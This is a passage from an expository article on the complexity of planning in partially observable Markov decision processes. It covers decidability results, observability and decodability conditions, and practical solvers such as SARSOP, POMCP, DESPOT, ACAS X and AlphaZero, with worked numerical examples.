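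The designer has to choose the memory limit in advance. A string of letters is finite, so a policy with enough memory can always carry it out. The undecidability results for automata therefore still apply when a policy may use any finite amount of memory, as Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013) observe in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*.

Restricting policies to finite memory can make the problem decidable. Deciding whether a finite-memory policy can achieve the maximum average reward of 1 with probability 1 is EXP-complete, while the same question for infinite-memory policies is undecidable. If the required average is some threshold below 1, the problem is undecidable for both.

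### Classes that algorithms can handle

Recent work has found classes of POMDPs with unbounded horizons that algorithms can solve or approximate without restricting the policy. These classes limit how much information the agent can lose. In Condon and Lipton's proof, by contrast, the agent knows the starting state, but hidden coin flips make it less and less certain of its current state, and no observation ever corrects this.

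In February 2026, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues introduced posterior-deterministic POMDPs, which rule out this kind of loss. In these POMDPs, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so an agent that knows its state never loses track of it. The delivery robot from the first section is an example because the corridor it is in never changes, even though its camera readings are noisy. Another example is any problem in which the agent faces one of several MDPs, drawn at random at the start with known probabilities.

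For this class, an algorithm can approximate, to any precision, the best chance of reaching a goal. It builds a tree of possible beliefs and narrows the gap between lower and upper bounds on that chance. When an agent stays among the same possible states for long enough, either it can use its observations to tell different kinds of state apart with any desired confidence, or it can have only finitely many different beliefs. In both cases, the algorithm eventually stops.

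Planning can also be decidable when an agent loses information, provided it keeps getting that information back. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies POMDPs in which the agent is certain to learn its exact state again and again. It asks whether a policy can meet a long-run requirement, such as visiting a charger infinitely often, with probability 1. The algorithm tracks which states are possible and ignores their probabilities, which turns the POMDP into a finite MDP.

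Without revelations, this simplification can give wrong answers. Suppose an agent eventually moves from A to B but never gets a signal. The set of possible states remains {A, B} forever, even though the probability of A falls towards zero. Revelations prevent such uncertainty from building up indefinitely, but they can be rare. Belly and colleagues give an example with n + 2 states in which the first revelation takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is more than a million steps for 22 states.

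They also compared their algorithm with three deep reinforcement learning methods on a small benchmark, and none matched it. The learners trained for only 10,000 steps with default settings, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a well-tuned learner could do.

In September 2026, Asadi and colleagues studied average reward in problems where every transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. A sensor that either reports the exact state or reports nothing would meet this condition. They proved that approximating the best average reward is EXP-complete, and that it is EXP-hard for any fixed error below 1/2, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such an error, whether or not P equals NP.

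The finite-horizon problem with occasional sightings of the state was also hard, but only because the agent had to play perfectly in an extremely unlikely case. Over an infinite run, unlikely events can determine the outcome. The hardness proof uses a POMDP where safe states give a reward of 1, unsafe states give 0, and the agent can never leave an unsafe state. Each step from a safe state has some chance of sending the agent back to the start. The agent's average reward is 1 if it can stay safe with certainty. If every policy carries some risk, the agent keeps running that risk until it fails, so its average reward is 0.

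### Agents with finite lifetimes

An agent that will take at most a known number of steps never faces the undecidable problem, because its best policy is computable in principle. An agent with an uncertain lifetime also avoids the problem if it accepts a small error. A 5% chance of shutdown after every step has the same effect on expected reward as a discount factor of 0.95, so planning 104 steps ahead is enough for the error of 0.1 used above.

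The instances in the undecidability proof also need very long plans. Rote estimates that if a machine halts after m steps, the string must repeat its transcript about 5 × 4^(m²) times. For a machine that halts after ten steps, this is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ repetitions. An agent that had taken a billion actions per second since the Big Bang would have taken about 4 × 10²⁶ actions. In that many actions, its chance of success would be at most about 1% whether or not the machine halted, so it would lose almost nothing by giving up immediately.

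A finite lifetime makes the problem decidable, but the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete, so an agent that plans for thousands of steps may still have no practical way to find the best policy.

Engineers who verify automatic controllers are more likely to encounter the undecidable version, because they often want to know the probability that a system will ever reach some state. Setting a deadline makes the question decidable, but the answer then covers only the time up to the deadline.

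Even without a deadline for reaching the goal, a program can try longer and longer plans and keep the best one so far, and that plan's chance of success will get arbitrarily close to the highest possible. Asadi and colleagues cite a similar result for average reward, where some policy with finite memory always comes as close to the best value as desired. But no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether a much better plan remains to be found, so the program has no reliable test for when to stop.

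## Observations informative enough to make planning tractable

In the formula games, observations give no evidence about the hidden clause, but most real sensors give some evidence at every step. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, proved that this difference removes most of the hardness if a near-optimal policy is good enough. Their condition restricts only the sensors, not how actions change the state. This suits engineering, where designers can often add a sensor but usually can't change how the system behaves.

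### The observability condition

Any belief b implies a probability for each possible observation. Write Ob for the list of these probabilities. A POMDP is γ-observable if, at every step and for every pair of beliefs b and b′,

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖₁.

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. Two beliefs that differ a lot must therefore predict clearly different observations. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and describes the sensor. (It has nothing to do with the discount factor, which has the same symbol.)

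Suppose the delivery robot has a sensor that reports the correct corridor 80% of the time. If the robot's belief that it is in the east corridor is 0.9, the predicted probability of the report "east" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If its belief is 0.5, the predicted probability is 0.5. The beliefs differ by 0.4 and the predictions by 0.24, a ratio of 0.6. The ratio is the same for every pair of beliefs, so γ = 0.6. A perfect sensor has γ = 1. In the formula games γ = 0, because all beliefs about the hidden clause give the same predicted observations.

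It is not enough that the sensor can tell any two states apart. In a counterexample by Golowich and colleagues, each clause has two versions. With three clauses and four signals, it looks like this:

| Hidden clause | Signals from version A | Signals from version B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| Second | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Third | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

Any two of the six states produce clearly different signals. But if the version changes randomly at every step, each clause produces all four signals equally often, so the agent never learns which clause is hidden.

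### How old information fades

Two robots are in the east corridor, both with the 80% sensor. The first has its location in memory, while the second has lost its memory and starts from a belief of 0.5. After ten readings, the second robot assigns an average probability of 2.5% to the west corridor, and after 20 readings only 0.2%. The first robot's initial knowledge then gives it almost no advantage, because recent readings supply the same information.

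Golowich and colleagues proved that this happens in every γ-observable POMDP, whatever the agent does. Moving to a new state can't increase the difference between two beliefs, because the same transition probabilities apply to both. A new observation usually reduces that difference.

The proof is difficult because a misleading observation can increase the difference between two beliefs. For example, if a sensor that is right 99% of the time reports "west", a robot that was 99.99% sure it was in the east corridor becomes 99% sure, while a robot that was 50% sure becomes 1% sure. Such reports are rare if the first robot's belief is accurate, so the proof bounds the average difference, which shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. In 2007, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour had proved a slower, polynomial rate, at which the agent might need to remember more steps than the whole task contains.

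### Planning over a short window

Because old information fades, the planner can work with a window of the last L actions and observations. It pretends that it knew nothing L steps ago, starts from a uniform belief, and updates that belief using the window. It then runs value iteration with windows in place of states:

V̂ₕ(w) = maxₐ E[ R + V̂ₕ₊₁(w′) ].

Here V̂ₕ(w) is the estimated future reward at step h after window w, E is the average over possible next observations, and w′ is the window after the newest action and observation replace the oldest.

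With two actions and two observations, there are about a million windows of ten steps, compared with 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ histories of 100 steps.

Small belief errors add up over the task. To keep the total loss below ε over H steps, the proof requires an average belief error of at most ε/(2H²). This is a strict standard, but exponential fading makes it cheap to meet. For S states, O observations and A actions, the window length and running time are roughly

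L = C · log(SH/ε) / γ⁴ and H · (OA)ᴸ,

where C is a constant. For a fixed γ, this is quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For comparison, if n = 1,000, then n³ is a billion, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰ and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

The result is consistent with the PSPACE-hardness of revealing POMDPs, because that hardness applies to computing the exact optimum. If the agent sees its state with probability 1/2 at each step, γ is at least 1/2, so the algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in quasipolynomial time.

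### The lower bound and its refuted assumption

Golowich and colleagues also proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can do much better. Let K be the largest of the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can compute the best expected reward to within 0.1 in time K^(o(log K / γ)), so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to log K / γ. This matches the algorithm's running time except for the power of γ.

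The proof chains many copies of the satisfiability game and adds a sensor that shows the agent the whole state with probability γ at each step. The agent usually sees the clause in time to satisfy it. But with enough copies, it will almost certainly play some without seeing the clause in time, and it can reliably win those only if one assignment satisfies the whole formula. For a formula with 100 variables and γ = 1/2, the chain contains about 2.8 trillion games.

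The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, so the theorem no longer rules out a faster planner. The reduction is still valid, and it implies that a polynomial-time planner for a fixed γ would solve satisfiability in time roughly exponential in √n, where n is the number of variables. A much slower satisfiability algorithm would be enough to refute the hypothesis, so whether a polynomial-time planner exists is still an open question.

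### Decodable POMDPs

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, November 2026) replaces observability with a weaker condition that is easier to check. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule, possibly randomized, guesses the state correctly from the current observation alone with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. For the 80% sensor, the rule is to believe the reading, and ρ = 0.8.

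The delivery robot's camera reports a window with probability 0.8 in the east corridor and 0.3 in the west. If the robot guesses "east" whenever the camera reports a window and "west" otherwise, it is right 80% of the time in the east corridor but only 70% in the west. The best rule for worst-case accuracy is to also guess "west" after a random 9% of window reports, which makes the robot right about 73% of the time in both corridors.

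In general, a rule for guessing the state from an observation is a set of probabilities, one for each pair of observation and guessed state. The chance of a correct guess in any state is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so linear programming finds the best rule in polynomial time.

Computing the best γ is NP-hard. It depends on the two beliefs that are hardest to tell apart, and these may spread over large groups of states. Dobson and colleagues show this hardness with a sensor built from a network whose points are the states. Each reading concerns one link chosen at random. The reading is always "plus" if the agent is at one end of the link, always "minus" if it is at the other end, and a coin flip if it is anywhere else. A belief spread evenly over one part of the network is hard to distinguish from one spread over the rest if few links join the two parts. Finding γ therefore amounts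 to finding the split with the fewest links between its two parts relative to their sizes, which is a known NP-hard problem.

Planning for decodable POMDPs is also quasipolynomial for any fixed ρ, but the algorithm does not depend on old information fading. Over a long enough window, at least one of the agent's guesses is almost certainly right, though the agent doesn't know which. If it knew when it last guessed correctly, it could compute its belief exactly from that point. The planner therefore stores the recent window and a probability, rounded to a grid, for each possible time of the last correct guess. These probabilities can carry information from the distant past.

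This matters when one fact is much harder to observe than the rest of the state. In an example from the paper, the states form two equal groups, and the agent never leaves its group. Half of the observations narrow the state down to two candidates, one in each group. The others give a faint hint about the group. With 10,000 states per group, the agent needs roughly 200,000 observations to identify its group with 95% accuracy, so old information about the group stays useful for a long time. Yet picking one of the two candidates at random gives the correct state at least a quarter of the time, so the problem is decodable with ρ ≥ 1/4.

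Every γ-observable POMDP is ρ-decodable with ρ ≥ γ²/9. Decodability also covers problems where each observation is compatible with at most m states, since a random guess among those states gives ρ ≥ 1/m. OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a related condition, and the authors then extended it to decodable POMDPs.

### How large the constants are

For a task with two states, two actions, two observations, 100 steps, an allowed loss of 0.1 and the 80% sensor, a window of about 50 readings is accurate enough for the proof in the corridor example. In general, Golowich and colleagues prove only that each step shrinks the difference between beliefs by an average factor of 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰, which here gives a window of about 120 trillion steps. A second proof in the same paper, with a better dependence on γ, still gives more than 8 million steps. Since the task has only 100 steps, neither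 guarantee saves any work compared with storing the full history.

Dobson and colleagues have an explicit and much shorter window:

L = (2/ρ) · ln(4H²/ε), rounded up.

This gives 33 steps for the same task. But the planner also needs a separate entry for every rounded list of probabilities, and the paper's bound on the number of entries is above 10²⁵⁰. Listing all the histories takes less computation for tasks shorter than about 700 steps.

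These figures are upper bounds from proofs, and a practical program could use a short window without any guarantee. The theorems explain why such a program might work, but they don't predict how long it would take.

### When a few beliefs stand for all the others

An earlier explanation for easy POMDPs concerns the beliefs that can arise. In *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* (2007), Hsu, Lee and Rong tried to explain the speed of point-based solvers, which plan for a sample of beliefs and apply the results to similar ones. Their main example was Tag, a benchmark in which a robot chases a target around a grid of 29 cells. The robot knows its own position but sees the target only when both are in the same cell. Tag has 870 states, and researchers considered it very challenging when it first appeared, but two years later a solver found a good policy in under a minute.

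Hsu and colleagues measured difficulty by the covering number, which is the smallest number of beliefs such that every reachable belief lies within a distance δ of one of them. They proved that, for discounted rewards, planning takes time polynomial in this number. Their algorithm searches the tree of possible beliefs to a limited depth and reuses a stored value whenever it reaches a belief close to one it has already evaluated at the same depth.

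In Tag, the robot's known position rules out most states, so each belief spreads over only about 29 of them. For δ = 0.1, a simple grid over beliefs about all 870 states would have around 10³⁴⁰⁰ points. Using the known position reduces this to about 10⁷³, but that bound is still far too large to explain why Tag can be solved in under a minute.

Good solvers also concentrate on beliefs that arise under good policies. Hsu and colleagues proved that approximate planning is still NP-hard even when a small cover exists for the beliefs reachable under an optimal policy, but that it takes polynomial time when the cover is given. The hard part is finding the relevant beliefs, and in practice solvers use heuristics and sampling to look for them.

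Small covers and observability are different conditions, and a POMDP can satisfy either one without the other. Golowich and colleagues describe a POMDP with γ = 1/2 where every cover is exponentially large. The agent sees its state half the time, but during a long run of steps when it doesn't, its actions can produce a huge number of different beliefs. Such runs are rare, so they hardly affect average reward. Tag has a small cover, but its γ is 0 because all target positions outside the robot's cell look the same, and its ρ is only 1/28.

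In experiments on several small benchmarks, *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* found that the covering number predicted difficulty far better than the number of states did. Researchers still use the idea, for example to analyse a solver in *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025). *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) applies it to evaluating a policy from recorded data, where a cover of the belief space can replace a count of histories, which grows exponentially with the horizon.

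### Learning with informative observations

All these planners are given the POMDP's probabilities in advance. An agent that has to learn them may need exponentially many attempts in the worst case, for example when the environment is a combination lock. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) proved that a polynomial number is enough if the POMDP is weakly revealing. Unlike observability, this condition measures differences by the square root of the sum of squares, but the two conditions are equivalent up to factors that depend on the numbers of states and observations.

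The algorithm keeps every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one. It picks the model whose optimal policy has the highest predicted reward, follows that policy for one attempt, and adds the result to the data. If the prediction was accurate, the policy is good, and otherwise the result helps rule out the model.

A single observation can't distinguish all the states when there are more states (S) than observations (O). Liu and colleagues therefore also cover problems where a short sequence of future observations reveals the current state. Observability can't hold when S exceeds O, and decodability is limited because ρ can be at most O/S.

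The polynomial bound applies only to the number of attempts. Choosing the most promising model and computing its optimal policy can still take impractically long, so Liu and colleagues describe their algorithm as computationally inefficient.

### Real tasks that fail the conditions

Tasks with many hidden variables can fail the condition that observations be informative enough, even when every sensor is good. If a machine has 20 yes/no variables, each with an independent 80% sensor, the chance that all 20 readings are right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, and no guessing rule has a better chance in every state. With ρ = 0.012, the window for a 100-step task would be over 2,000 steps. The value of γ is even smaller, at most 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. There are 2²⁰ states, so the running time is exponential in the number of variables anyway.

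The conditions also fail when a fact stays hidden for a long time, as when a disease causes no symptoms for years. While none of the agent's observations depend on the fact, γ is 0. A test that reveals the fact may help a great deal, but the conditions require informative observations at every step, whether or not the agent runs a test.

Evidence can also arrive in pieces that never repeat. In the game Battleship, which Dobson and colleagues use as an example of a POMDP, each shot reveals whether one square contains part of a ship. There are billions of possible layouts, but each shot has only two possible results, so ρ is close to zero. A short window would not work either, because a player who forgot the early shots would have to repeat them.

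Opponents may hide information deliberately. In two-player Texas hold'em poker, a player who sees only their own two cards can't tell which of 1,225 possible hands the opponent holds. The opponent's bets usually give some evidence, but they give none if the opponent bets the same way with strong and weak hands, and γ is then 0 until the cards are shown. As Liu and colleagues note, learning programs have still succeeded at poker and at the strategy game StarCraft, where players also see only part of the state, so informative observations at every step can't explain those successes.

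## Search from the current situation and learned evaluation

A POMDP policy assigns an action to every belief that might arise, but an agent needs only one action at a time. Many practical planners therefore use online planning, in which they look ahead from the current situation, choose an action, observe the result and plan again. This avoids listing all the states or storing a complete policy, but the computation needed to look ahead grows exponentially with depth.

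### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the time needed for a near-optimal decision in an MDP need not depend on the number of states. Their algorithm requires only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. With two actions and ten samples of each, it works like this:

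1. From the current state, run the simulator ten times for each action, which gives 20 next states.
2. Do the same from each of those states, and continue down to a chosen depth.
3. Give every state at the bottom of this tree a value of 0.
4. Work back up. An action's value is its reward plus the discounted average value of its ten sampled next states, and a state's value is that of its best action.
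5. Take the best action at the top, observe the real next state and start again.

*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) writes the fourth step as

Q̂_d(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (1/C) · Σᵢ V̂_{d−1}(sᵢ′), with V̂_d(s) = maxₐ Q̂_d(s, a).

Here C is the number of samples per action, d is the number of levels below the state, and s₁′ to s_C′ are the sampled next states. This is value iteration with a sample average in place of the exact average.

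The number of states doesn't matter, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. A planner can learn little from ten samples about which of a trillion states will come next, but it only needs to estimate the average value of the next state. The error in that estimate depends on how much the values vary and on the sample size.

With k actions and depth H, the bottom of the tree has (kC)ᴴ states. In the example, depth 3 gives 20³ = 8,000 and depth 10 gives about 10¹³. A computer that handled a billion states per second would make the depth-3 decision instantly and the depth-10 decision in just under three hours. Depth 3 would need the same 8,000 states in the first section's MDP with 80 yes/no variables, where one pass of value iteration took 38 million years.

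Guaranteeing near-optimality requires far more. Suppose there are two actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.95, so the total discounted reward is at most 20. To guarantee a policy whose value is within 1 of the best, the proof's formulas require a depth of 203 and about 10¹³ samples of each action at every state. The tree would then have around 10²⁷⁰⁰ states.

Kearns and colleagues also proved that exponential growth is unavoidable for a planner that has only a simulator. Their hard example is a combination lock, an environment that gives reward only after one exact sequence of actions. It is a binary tree with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Simulator calls that don't reach the reward give no hint of where it is, so a planner has to try a large share of the 2ᴴ sequences.

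Easier problems can be solved with smaller trees. If actions have deterministic effects, one sample of each is enough, and the example's tree at depth 10 shrinks to 1,024 leaves. A planner can also merge copies of the same state at the same depth, so if only 500 states are reachable, no level has more than 500 nodes. Exact copies rarely occur when states are continuous, so *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) replaces the separate subtrees with layers of sampled states that all branches share.

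### Solving for a sample of beliefs

Point-based solvers plan in advance, but only for selected beliefs. They use the fact that a plan's expected reward is a linear function of the belief. If the delivery robot from the first section assigns probability p to the east corridor, opening the left door has an expected reward of 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. Opening the right door has an expected reward of 10 − 30p, and staying put has 0. The best action is the one whose line is highest at p, so the robot should open the left door if p is above 2/3, the right door if p is below 1/3, and otherwise stay put.

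That answer covers a single step. A longer plan consists of an action and a follow-up plan for each possible observation, so the number of plans grows quickly. With four actions and two observations, there are 4 one-step plans, up to 64 two-step plans, up to 16,384 with three steps and about a billion with four. An exact solver can delete any plan that is never the best, but the number remaining usually still grows exponentially.

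*Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) describes a solver that keeps only the best plan for each belief in a sample. With 100 sampled beliefs, the solver stores at most 100 plans, and each update takes polynomial time. At any other belief, the agent uses whichever stored plan is best there. The solver then adds beliefs by simulating actions from those it already has, because beliefs drawn at random cover the space poorly once there are 100 or more states.

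This method keeps one useful guarantee. If the initial values are low enough, the computed value never exceeds the true optimum, and more updates can only improve it. There is also an upper limit on the error,

error ≤ (R_max − R_min) · δ / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards and δ is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest sampled one. In Tag, the benchmark where a robot chases a target it can rarely see, rewards range from −10 to 10 and γ is 0.95. Even with δ = 0.1, the formula allows an error of 800. A robot that always moves north scores about −20 and the best solvers score about −6, so the formula guarantees nothing useful.

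In practice, the choice of beliefs matters more than this bound suggests. Pineau and colleagues handled problems with about 1,000 states, roughly ten times as many as earlier methods. *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) concentrated on beliefs that arise under optimal policies, and its solver has since handled a problem with 247,808 states. Hsu and colleagues used careful sampling of this kind to solve Tag in less than five seconds.

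### Tree search over beliefs

For larger problems, even storing one belief as a list of probabilities is impractical. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced POMCP, an online planner that represents the belief as a collection of sampled states. After each real action and observation, POMCP simulates the action from those states and keeps the resulting states whose simulated observation matches the real one.

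To choose an action, POMCP runs thousands of simulated futures, each from a state drawn from this collection. It stores the histories it has tried in a tree, with the average reward that followed each one. Within the tree, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

V(ha) + c · √(ln N(h) / N(ha)),

where h is the history so far, V(ha) is the average reward after taking a, and N counts visits. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has visited a history 100 times, trying one action 90 times with an average of 5 and another 10 times with an average of 4. With c = 3, their scores are 5.7 and 6.0, so the search tries the second action again. Once a simulation leaves the tree, it continues with random moves or a simple rule, known as a rollout policy, and POMCP adds one new history to the tree.

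This search mostly explores promising actions, whereas sparse sampling explores every action equally. Silver and Veness used it on a version of the game Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and on Pocman, a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states in which the player can't see the whole maze. Without any hints about strategy, POMCP averaged 260 points in Pocman, while a method that compared the available moves by random play, with no tree, averaged 130. In Battleship the tree added little, because the moves differ only slightly in value.

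They also proved that POMCP's estimates converge to the optimal values if it starts from the correct belief, but convergence can be very slow. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2007 result by Coquelin and Munos that the worst-case time is a tower of repeated exponentials, and demonstrates the weakness with a problem that has only ten states. A person crossing a dark bridge can step forward or back for a penalty of 1, or call for rescue for a penalty of 20 plus the distance from the start. The best plan is to keep walking, but POMCP's rollout policy is to call for rescue immediately. Each step forward increases the penalty for the simulated rescue, so walking looks like a mistake. POMCP therefore calls for rescue at the start, although there are fewer than 180,000 plans of up to ten steps to compare.

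The planner DESPOT draws a fixed set of scenarios in advance, typically 500. A scenario is a starting state together with all the random numbers that determine what happens later. DESPOT then searches for a policy that does well on average across the scenarios. A full tree of depth D with A actions and O observations has about AᴰOᴰ histories, but only about AᴰK of them occur in K scenarios.

The planner can overfit by choosing a policy that suits the sampled scenarios but fails on others. In one test, an explorer could cross rough ground to reach a treasure, with a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle on each move. The best choice was to stay put. When the explorer's sensor had 50 possible readings, each reading occurred in only a few scenarios, and the planner set off in about half of the runs because it underestimated the risk. Penalizing large policies restored the correct choice.

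DESPOT also has a guarantee that, if some near-optimal policy has a decision tree with n nodes, the number of scenarios needed is roughly proportional to n · ln(nAO). For n = 50 nodes, A = 5 actions and O = 30 observations, this is about 450. The guarantee does not help with the formula games from the second section, which may need a separate decision for each of exponentially many histories. A small policy can also be hard to find, since the NP-hardness result of Hsu and colleagues holds even when an optimal policy has a compact description. The number of histories, AᴰK, still grows exponentially with depth, so DESPOT searches only part of its tree in the time available.

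The table gives average scores from experiments by Ye and colleagues, who allowed the two online planners one second per move. In Rock Sample, a rover has to find out which rocks are valuable. Laser Tag is a version of Tag with a noisy range finder.

| Problem | States | Observations | SARSOP | POMCP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge crossing | 10 | 1 | −7.4 | −20.0 | −7.4 |
| Tag | 870 | 30 | −6.0 | −7.1 | −6.2 |
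| Laser Tag | 4,830 | 1.5 million | Could not run | −19.6 | −8.5 |
| Rock Sample, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 3 | 21.6 | 18.1 | 21.8 |
| Rock Sample, 15 rocks | 7.4 million | 3 | Could not run | 12.2 | 18.6 |
| Pocman | 10⁵⁶ | 1,024 | Could not run | 294 | 318 |

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, since POMCP does well on the largest problem and fails on the smallest. The comparison somewhat favours DESPOT, whose creators ran it. Silver and Veness had reported higher POMCP scores on Rock Sample (20.0 and 15.3) than it found, and the planners did not always use the same rollout policies.

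### Planners in real vehicles

DESPOT has steered a driverless golf cart among pedestrians in real time, and it was part of the mine-detection system that won a 2015 robotics competition. A more ambitious application is ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tell them how to avoid it. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes two sources of uncertainty: sensors give noisy readings of the aircraft's positions and speeds, and pilots vary in how they behave.

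ACAS X does most of its planning before take-off. Its designers describe an encounter by a few variables, such as the difference in altitude, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft are closest. They model the encounter as an MDP, solve it by working backwards as in value iteration, and store a score for each manoeuvre in each of millions of states. In flight, the system estimates the probability of each state and averages the stored scores, weighted by those probabilities.

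This shortcut assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so it gives no value to gathering information. Using it with a discount factor of 0.95, the delivery robot would value staying put at 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, because it would expect to know its corridor one step later. A camera reading would give the same benefit but carry a penalty of 1, so the robot would stay put forever. The shortcut suits aircraft much better because their sensors keep tracking nearby traffic whatever the pilot does.

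Developers test ACAS X instead of proving that it is near-optimal. They have simulated billions of flight hours, according to *ACAS X a family of next generation collision avoidance systems*, a project page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC. The version for unmanned aircraft completed a flight test on a NASA drone in 2014, and the standards body RTCA published requirements for the airliner version in 2018.

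### Learned evaluation in place of depth

Sparse sampling gives the states at the bottom of its tree a value of 0, which may be badly wrong. Kearns and colleagues point out that the planner can use an estimate from another source instead. If that estimate is never wrong by more than e, it adds at most γᴴ · e to the error at the top of a tree of depth H.

In the third section's example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, a planner that ignored rewards beyond its search depth had to look 104 steps ahead to keep the error below 0.1. With estimates accurate to within 1, it needs only 45 steps, and with estimates accurate to within 0.2, only 14. With 20 branches per step, going from 104 steps to 14 reduces the tree from about 10¹³⁵ states to about 10¹⁸. That is still too many to search in full, so strong programs also learn which branches to ignore.

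AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, does both. Its neural network takes a position and produces an estimate of the expected result and a probability for each move. The tree search resembles POMCP's, but the network's estimate replaces the rollout, and the search favours moves with a high value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of visits to the position. The search almost never tries a move if the network gave it a probability near zero.

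During training, the program uses the search to play games against itself, then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 predecessor that played only Go, played 4.9 million training games in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

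During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. An empty Go board allows about 130,000 two-move sequences, so the search could look far ahead only by ignoring nearly all possible sequences. Search still made the program much stronger. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, while its network alone was rated 3,055, below the 3,739 of the program that beat Lee Sedol.

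Go has no discount factor, so an error at the bottom of the tree can reach the top undiminished. Looking further ahead helps mainly because positions closer to the end of the game are easier to judge.

### Why Go is both hard and playable

Go is hard in the sense of complexity theory. In 1983, J. M. Robson proved that deciding which player can force a win from a given position is EXP-complete for boards of any size, under the Japanese rule for repeated captures. In the formula games from the second section, each player sets a variable once, which makes the game PSPACE-complete. If players can change the variables again and again, a game can last exponentially many moves, and finding the winner becomes EXP-complete. Go allows similarly long fights, because the Japanese rule forbids only the immediate recapture of a single stone. (Under rules that forbid repeating any earlier position, the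 exact complexity is an open question.)

Robson's theorem, like any EXP-completeness result, rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that is correct on every instance, which here means every position on every size of board. AlphaZero plays only on the 19 by 19 board, which has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Because that number is finite, a table could in principle list the best move for each position, and looking up a move would take a fixed amount of time. Even perfect play on this board would therefore be consistent with Robson's theorem.

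AlphaZero does not play perfectly either. Its superhuman strength means that it beats the best human players, who also make mistakes, and it can do this without knowing who would win with perfect play. Exhaustive search determined the winner for the 5 by 5 board in 2002, but nobody knows the answer for 19 by 19. AlphaZero trains on positions from its own games, whereas Robson's proof uses specially constructed ones. Researchers have trained opponents that beat superhuman Go programs by steering them into unusual positions.

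The theorem implies that if a program of this type were extended to boards of every size, with a network and a search that both ran in polynomial time, it would misjudge some positions on infinitely many board sizes, however well it was trained. The theorem does not show how large those boards are or whether such positions would come up in play.

### The effective horizon

Go programs know the rules and can simulate moves before making them. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, often succeeds without that advantage, but it fails in other cases that look similar. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) looks for a property of environments that predicts whether it will succeed.

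The BRIDGE dataset contains 155 deterministic MDPs based on standard benchmarks, including 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games and 33 MiniGrid mazes. For each MDP, a program enumerated every reachable state and tabulated the result of every action, so the optimal policy and the predictions of different theories could be calculated exactly. Horizons were limited to between 10 and 200 steps to keep the tables manageable.

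They then ran two popular algorithms for five million steps on each MDP. PPO adjusts a policy directly, while DQN learns to estimate the value of each action. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the MDPs and DQN in 117.

Existing theory did not explain these results. In the worst case, only one sequence of actions earns a reward, and a learner with A actions and a horizon of T may need about T · Aᵀ/2 steps to find it. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, that is about 10²⁵ steps, but both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million.

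Suppose an agent scores each action by the average reward it would get if it took that action and then acted at random until the end of the episode. In 104 of the 155 MDPs, always choosing the action with the highest score is optimal. PPO solved 80 of those 104 (77%), but only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this pattern into an algorithm called GORP, short for "greedy over random policy". At each time step, it tries every sequence of k actions and follows each with m episodes of random play. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. There are T time steps, Aᵏ sequences and m episodes of T steps each, so the total cost is

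T² · Aᵏ · m = T² · Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A m.

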